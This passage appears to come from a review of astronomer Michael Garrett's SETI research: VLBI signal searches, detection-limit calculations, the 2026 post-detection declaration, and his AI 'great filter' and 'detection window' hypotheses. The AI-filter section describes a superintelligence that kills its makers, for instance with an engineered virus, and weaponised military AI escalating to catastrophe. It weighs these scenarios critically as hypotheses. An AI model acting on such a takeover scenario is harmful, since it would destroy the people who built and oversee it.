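The extra stars matter more at greater distances, where there were few limits before. The team estimated that fewer than 0.039% of stars within 200 parsecs have transmitters above 2.5 × 10¹⁴ watts. But the total of 288,315 stars overstates the search's reach. Half the stars are more than about 2,600 parsecs away, and only about a tenth of the stars in the Green Bank fields were close enough, and near enough to the centre of the beam, for the telescope to detect a 10¹⁵-watt transmitter. Gas between the stars can also smear out or dim a narrow signal from beyond a few hundred parsecs.

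### SETI with VLBI

Garrett also argued for using VLBI in SETI, though others had already tried it. *The First Very Long Baseline Interferometric SETI Experiment* (Rampadarath, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) describes an eight-hour observation of the star Gliese 581 with Australian telescopes in 2007. The team found 222 potential signals and ruled them all out.

The main attraction of VLBI is protection from interference. A mobile phone near one telescope doesn't affect another 1,000 kilometres away, so its signal largely disappears when the correlator combines the two. *SETI surveys of the nearby and distant universe* (Garrett, 2018) lists other advantages. Ten telescopes form 45 pairs, and a real signal should appear in all of them, which would help confirm one that never repeated. The signal may change in frequency and strength, but its position on the sky should stay fixed during a short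 observation. Wide-field VLBI can also search many stars and galaxies at once. If astronomers found a transmitter, VLBI might show what it was attached to. At 1,000 parsecs, it could follow a planet's orbit, or detect within a day the movement of a spacecraft travelling at 1% of the speed of light.

His trial on archive data was much less powerful than those arguments suggest. It used less than nine minutes of data, in channels 31,250 hertz wide, which greatly dilute a narrow signal. For a galaxy in the field, the limit was 1.4 × 10²⁸ watts, or nearly 40 times the Sun's total output. He called the analysis preliminary.

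Wandia, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *An Interferometric SETI Observation of Kepler-111 b*, did better with channels 488 hertz wide. In November 2019 they used the European VLBI Network to observe a bright calibration source close in the sky to Kepler-111, a star with at least one planet. They noticed a feature in the data near 1,420.4 megahertz, the frequency of neutral hydrogen. It appeared even when they combined data from telescopes thousands of kilometres apart, which should have removed any local signal.

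They suspected that hydrogen in the Milky Way caused the feature. VLBI should not detect such spread-out gas, but the gas could still raise the noise in every telescope at that frequency. To check, they observed one source far from the plane of the galaxy, where there is little hydrogen, and another close to it, where there is a lot. The feature appeared only in the second, where it was prominent. It was an artefact that coarser data would have hidden. They left out the affected channels, which spanned about 0.3 megahertz around a frequency that SETI researchers have favoured since 1959 as an obvious place for a deliberate signal.

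### What finding nothing can show

In the remaining channels, Wandia and colleagues found no signal. They calculated the weakest transmitter they could have detected as

EIRP = 4πR² × n × N × √(Δν / (p × t)),

where R is the distance to the star, n the number of times a signal must exceed the noise, N the noise of the array expressed as the brightness of a source, Δν the channel width, p the number of polarisations and t the observing time.

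Kepler-111 is 657 parsecs away, or 2.03 × 10¹⁹ metres, and a sphere of that radius has an area of 5.2 × 10³⁹ square metres. The noise was 14.4 janskys, or 1.44 × 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre per hertz. The sensitivity also depends on the square root of the channel width (488 hertz) divided by the number of polarisations (two) times the observing time (240 seconds), which is about 1. Multiplying these three figures by five, for a signal five times the noise, gives a detection limit of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ watts. Wandia and colleagues round this to 4 × 10¹⁵, equivalent to about 400 Arecibo radars. But their search required a signal to reach seven times the noise, so about 5 × 10¹⁵ watts would be a fairer limit.

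The limit applies to one star, during two ten-minute scans on one day, across less than 8 megahertz of the radio spectrum. The Breakthrough Listen limits cover many more stars and frequencies, but they also assume a transmitter that is nearly always on and aimed at Earth. An Arecibo-like beam covers roughly a ten-millionth of the sky at a time, so it would almost never hit Earth by accident. A transmitter radiating in all directions would need about 10¹³ watts, close to humanity's total power consumption.

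With Saide and Heeralall-Issur, Garrett simulated how Earth's mobile-phone masts would look from nearby stars. Masts are a useful example because a civilisation like ours leaks their signals into space without trying to be noticed. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), Garrett points out that within 50 years the sources of Earth's radio emissions have changed from a few powerful fixed transmitters to billions of weak, mobile ones that spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies.

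A search like Breakthrough Listen's would be poor at finding mobile networks, which spread their power over millions of hertz. Based on Breakthrough Listen's Green Bank limit, a detectable signal from the nearest star, 1.3 parsecs away, would need about 1.4 billion watts within about one hertz. The null results are therefore weak evidence about whether nearby stars have civilisations with technology like ours.

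### The 2026 Declaration of Principles

The International Academy of Astronautics, whose SETI committee Garrett chairs, has had guidelines since 1989 on what to do if a search succeeds. The committee revised them in 2010, when it was still thinking mainly about radio signals. In 2022 it set up a group to update them again, and the academy published the result in June 2026.

Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that in August 2025 they invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft, and 30 answered the main questionnaire. Most of those 30 were happy with the draft. In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) wrote that the process "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners, which overstates participation if it counts everyone on the mailing lists.

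Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), anyone who finds a possible signal should first try to verify it, ideally with different instruments and the help of more than one organisation. They need not disclose this work until they have confirmed the discovery, though they may have to say something to dispel rumours. If a candidate they have reported turns out to have a natural or human source, they should promptly say so. Once they and the other investigators agree that the evidence is credible, they should tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. They should publish the data in a peer-reviewed report and keep copies in at least two places.

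Chris Lintott, an Oxford astronomer who commented on earlier drafts of the guidelines, expects news of a signal to get out long before anyone is sure what it is, because checking it would involve hundreds or thousands of people. His comments appear in Ammon News' *Alien hunters update guidance on sharing news of possible intelligent life* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian article. Garrett told the same reporter that the discoverer would probably be someone who wasn't looking for aliens, and that the guidelines were written for that person.

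Social media was a major reason for the update. Garrett said that in 2010 it had seemed "a great thing", but that researchers now had to be careful about rumours distorting a discovery. He also worried about their safety, since it is easy to find out where people live and work. Under the new text, individual scientists have the right to refuse interviews, and their institutions should protect them. In the press release Garrett also cited deepfakes and automated misinformation. The declaration doesn't mention deepfakes or AI, but it calls for tamper-proof records, which would help to expose a fake.

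The clause on replying attracted the most attention. Kuper headlined his article *Don't reply! IAA, SETI agree to alien contact protocols*, and Geekspin went further with *Top scientists warn never to reply to alien contact*. The clause itself reads, "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." The consultations would take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and could end in a decision to reply. The drafters had debated how strong to make this clause. They decided not to ask organisations to sign the declaration, which nobody can enforce.

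There is also no procedure yet for the consultations. The declaration leaves that to a separate agreement, and it doesn't cover messages sent into space before anyone has detected a signal. Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, quotes Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, an organisation that studies such messages. Vakoch expects the UN to take the subject seriously only after a confirmed detection, and wants to keep trying to make contact in the meantime.

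## Two arguments linking AI to the failure to find alien civilisations

Garrett has published two explanations for the Great Silence, both centred on AI. In the first, AI destroys civilisations within a century or two after they learn to use radio. In the second, AI speeds up their progress until our telescopes can no longer detect anything they do.

Garrett wrote the first argument for the 2023 International Astronautical Congress and published it in Acta Astronautica in June 2024 as *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. The paper opens with sixty years of searches that had found nothing, including his own recount of the stars in Breakthrough Listen's fields. He also wrote a version for general readers in The Conversation.

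Garrett acknowledges that the idea was not new. Scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, were already discussing whether AI might revolutionise or destroy our world, according to Charbonneau's *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*. In May 2023, Bailey's *Could AI be the Great Filter?* put the question to intelligence professionals who deal with global catastrophic risks. Garrett's version centres on a race between AI and space settlement, and he used it to estimate how long a civilisation lasts.

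### How AI might end a civilisation

Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and that they develop AI and then ASI early in their history. Either AI or ASI could destroy them. Settling several planets would offer some protection, but it takes longer than building ASI, so almost all civilisations die out early.

Garrett describes two ways AI could destroy a civilisation. Before artificial superintelligence (ASI) exists, rival groups may turn AI into a weapon. Machines make decisions so quickly that a conflict could escalate far beyond anyone's intentions, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys both the people and their AI. Later, an ASI might no longer need its makers and might regard the energy and space they use as a nuisance. It could kill them, for example by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save them, because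 living bodies need a lot of maintenance and an ASI would gain little from the merger.

The virus would leave the ASI alive, which is a serious problem for the argument because an ASI that outlived its makers could spread through space, and we might expect to see it. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, first posted in 2012, Lewis argued that because we have neither seen such an AI nor been wiped out by one, AI takeovers can't be the main part of the filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raised the same problem in response to Garrett.

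Travel time would do little to stop machines from spreading across the galaxy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy. It could cross the galaxy's disc in roughly ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Ivliev expects surviving machines to spread quietly, through small probes and local factories, so a lack of giant structures wouldn't rule them out. But he would still expect some of their probes or other artefacts to have reached the Solar System or its neighbourhood.

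Garrett describes machine civilisations as well suited to space travel, and he takes the absence of any that span whole galaxies as further evidence for a filter. That absence is also evidence against the version of the filter in which ASI kills its makers and survives.

Garrett's best reply to Lewis's objection is that the disaster destroys the machines too. In The Conversation he imagines competing military AI systems that wipe out a whole civilisation, including themselves. This avoids the objection, but it makes weaponised AI the filter and no longer requires ASI. The war would also have to come early, because self-replicating probes could keep copying themselves after the civilisation that launched them had died. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects humanity to develop self-replicating machines within about a century of inventing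 radio. If other civilisations did the same, some could launch probes before they died.

### Whether other planets would be a refuge

Garrett argues that if a civilisation is spread over several planets and AI destroys one settlement, the others may survive and learn from its mistakes. Such a civilisation could also test advanced AI in isolated places without risking everyone. But he expects artificial superintelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or centuries.

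The evidence so far supports Garrett's view that AI is advancing faster than crewed spaceflight. In March 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Crewed spaceflight has shown no comparable progress. Astronauts in orbit still depend on supplies from Earth, the longest stay on the Moon was about three days, in 1972, and nobody has been to Mars.

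It is uncertain when ASI will arrive, despite fast progress in software. Ellery thinks language models are an unlikely route to ASI because they don't sense and act on the physical world. He considers systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning more promising.

It is less clear that settlements would protect anyone. Distance helps much less against an ASI that follows them than against a virus or a nuclear war on one planet. One reader of Centauri Dreams commented that superintelligent machines would reach a space colony before the colonists did, since they can withstand much greater acceleration. Companies already plan to put AI into space on a large scale. Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite designed as an orbital data centre, ahead of a filing for up to a million of them, and that Google and others have similar projects. These are commercial ambitions,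 as he points out, but they involve sending machines into space without settlers.

Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets, which he calls ironic. A civilisation that needs ASI to build a refuge on another planet would have to survive ASI until the refuge was ready.

### Turning a lifetime into a number of civilisations

To compare his scenario with the searches, Garrett used the Drake equation, which the American astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate how many civilisations in the Milky Way are communicating by radio at any one time:

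N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction with planets, and ne the average number of planets per system that are suitable for life. Life develops on a fraction fl of those planets, intelligence on a fraction fi of the planets with life, and advanced technology on a fraction fc of the planets with intelligence. L is the number of years a civilisation communicates by radio.

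All the terms except L, multiplied together, give the rate at which new civilisations appear. Garrett takes 0.1 a year for the three astronomical terms combined and 0.1 for the three about life, which makes 0.01 a year, or one new civilisation each century. The number that exist at once is that rate times their lifetime:

N = 0.01 × L.

If L is 100 to 200 years, N is 1 to 2 for the whole galaxy, presumably including us. Drake's own guesses for L ranged from 1,000 to 100 million years, according to *Astronomy*.

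In The Conversation, Garrett gives a shorter lifetime of under 100 years. He counts from 1960, when people could first send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimate for the arrival of ASI on Earth. A lifetime of 80 years would make N only 0.8, although he still writes of "a handful" of civilisations.

L is an average, so a few long-lived civilisations can raise it a great deal. Suppose 99 civilisations in 100 last 150 years and the other lasts ten million. The average is then about 100,000 years, and N is about 1,000. For Garrett's explanation to work, AI has to stop nearly all civilisations from lasting long. He argues that technology is now changing so fast that all civilisations will probably misjudge the consequences. Centauri Dreams found this too pessimistic and thought the word "probable" owed a lot to our own outlook.

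Garrett's calculation also depends on life being common. He calls his 0.1 for the biological terms optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the true value were one in ten million, even civilisations that lasted a million years would give an N of only 0.01, and the sky would be silent even without an AI filter. Ivliev cites Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who argue that our uncertainty about biology is large enough to make it plausible that we are alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. Garrett doesn't try to rule this out, since he assumes that other civilisations arise.

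The null results also do not favour a lifetime of 200 years over one of 10,000. With his other figures, a lifetime of 10,000 years gives 100 civilisations. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a low estimate, that is one for every billion stars. Steve Croft of the SETI Institute told Astronomy that searches had looked at over a million stars. Even if those searches would have detected any civilisation around those stars, their chance of finding one would have been about one in 1,000 for a lifetime of 10,000 years and one in 50,000 for 200 years, so astronomers should have expected to find nothing in either case.

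Garrett claims only that short lifetimes are consistent with the null results, which is true. He also argues that if only a handful of civilisations exist at a time, a search needs to cover nearly the whole sky, and that SETI researchers have paid too little attention to how much of the sky their instruments can observe at once. He told Astronomy that the first phase of the Square Kilometre Array will be about five times more sensitive than some of the big single dishes and observe roughly ten times as many stars at once.

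### Regulation that may be impossible

Garrett concludes that humanity should regulate AI strictly and globally, and that the survival of consciousness in the universe may depend on it. But he calls regulation "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". Countries have different priorities, and some would be tempted to break the rules for an advantage. AI research is spread across the world and advances faster than governments can legislate. In The Conversation he adds that rogue organisations would be hard to control even if every country agreed, and that governments are reluctant to limit military AI because it offers strategic advantages.

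With stakes this high, it is reasonable to recommend regulation even if it will probably fail. But the recommendation is in tension with the explanation for the Great Silence. If regulation has a fair chance of working here, it should have worked for some other civilisations too, and the Drake calculation shows that a few long-lived ones are enough to undermine the explanation. If almost no civilisation in the galaxy has managed it, our own chances look poor. Advanced Science News' *Could AI be the reason we haven't encountered alien civilizations?* (2024) was more hopeful, describing a hostile ASI as a worst case and global regulation as hard but "not impossible".

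### The detection window

In his 2025 paper *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett keeps the Drake equation but replaces its last term, L, with the detection window, the time when a civilisation gives off signs that our present instruments could detect. The civilisation itself may last far longer. He credits Carl Sagan with a similar idea from 1973, that we might be unable to detect a civilisation 1,000 years ahead of us. Garrett added to this by making the window's length depend on how fast technology grows.

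His model treats a civilisation's technological level, K, as a single number that grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(αt),

where K₀ is the starting level, t the time in years and α the growth rate. Below a level Kmin, its technology is too weak for us to notice from another star. Above Kmax, it works in ways our instruments can't pick up. The time it takes to get from one to the other is

window = ln(Kmax / Kmin) / α.

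Since α is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the window equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between Kmin and Kmax. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which takes about 20 doublings. The last column below shows each window multiplied by his rate of 0.01 new civilisations a year.

| Doubling time | Garrett's example | Window | Detectable civilisations |
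|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Pre-industrial society | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | Mid-to-late 20th century | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | Early AI era | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | Civilisation run by ASI | 20 years | 0.2 |

The result doesn't depend much on the millionfold gain, because a gain of 10¹⁵ would make each window only two and a half times as long. The doubling times matter more and have a weaker basis. The first two come from Buckminster Fuller, an American designer, who estimated that human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and about every 25 years by 1950. The five-year figure is Garrett's judgement of how much AI will speed up technology as a whole.

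The model also doesn't specify what K measures, or how a doubling of knowledge would change what a distant telescope could detect. Earth's history provides a partial check. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) dates the era of powerful analogue broadcasting from roughly 1930 to 1990. Those 60 years cover fewer than three doublings at the 25-year rate, whereas the model gives a window of 500 years. Earth also remains detectable in principle, because a sensitive enough receiver could pick up radio leakage from mobile networks and radar. Our history shows that one kind of signal can fade quickly, but it doesn't support the figures in the table.

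If Garrett is right that fast-growing civilisations soon disappear from view, searches will tend to find slow ones, which stay detectable for longer.

### Beacons and megastructures

Garrett discusses several ways a civilisation could stay visible for longer. It might be slow to replace expensive infrastructure, or limit its technology for safety. It might also improve its radio beacons and keep using them, since a narrowband signal remains an efficient way to attract attention. A beacon could run for millennia after its builders had moved on, and a Dyson sphere could last for millions of years.

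Such relics could easily outnumber the civilisations inside their detection windows. Suppose one new civilisation appears per century and one in a hundred leaves a beacon that runs for 10,000 years. On average, one beacon would then be operating at any time, the same as the number of detectable civilisations if each had a 100-year window. If one in a hundred built a megastructure that lasted a million years, the galaxy would contain about 100 megastructures.

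Garrett accepts that long-lived relics are possible, but says we might expect to have detected them already. That expectation seems too strong for the Milky Way. If there were 100 megastructures among its 100 billion stars, Project Hephaistos's search of about five million stars would have had roughly a 0.5% chance of including one.

Searches of other galaxies constrain the model more, because even technology we don't understand would still give off waste heat. Garrett's infrared work found no convincing case of a civilisation using a large share of its galaxy's starlight. If advanced civilisations are common and long-lived, nearly all of them must use much less energy than that. Garrett suggests that waste heat and other physical limits could hold back their growth.

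### Two explanations for the same silence

In Garrett's 2024 argument, if civilisations last 100 years, only one exists at a time. In his 2025 argument, they might last a million years, so that 10,000 exist at once, but we could still detect only one because each is detectable for just 100 years. A radio survey that finds nothing fits both arguments equally well. Finding an ancient beacon or a megastructure would favour the second, because it would show that at least some civilisations had advanced much further than the first allows.

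Garrett now prefers the second argument. In the 2025 paper he calls it a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with explanations based on rarity or self-destruction. In March 2026 he told Magnify that other planets might have intelligent life thousands or even millions of years old, and that it would be arrogant to expect our "stone age technology" to detect something 10,000 years more advanced. The magazine described this as his favourite theory. He repeated it in *SETI's blind spot* that July.

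Garrett's view of ASI changed greatly between 2024, when he expected it to end civilisations, and 2025, when he thought it could take them beyond what we can detect. He still warns that we may be unable to control AI. He ends the 2025 paper by asking whether human intelligence will survive to see a discovery, or whether our machines may be left to search for alien machines without us.

He is much more hopeful about AI as a research tool, and told Magnify it would be "fantastic" for understanding the universe. He told Astronomy that about 99.99% of the detections in a SETI survey are interference from our own radio systems, and sorting these signals is one immediate use for AI. He also wants AI to build accurate models of the natural universe and flag whatever doesn't fit, an approach that doesn't assume aliens use narrowband radio. In *SETI's blind spot* he supports deep surveys for broadband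 radio signals, in which AI would use observations at other wavelengths to eliminate natural sources.
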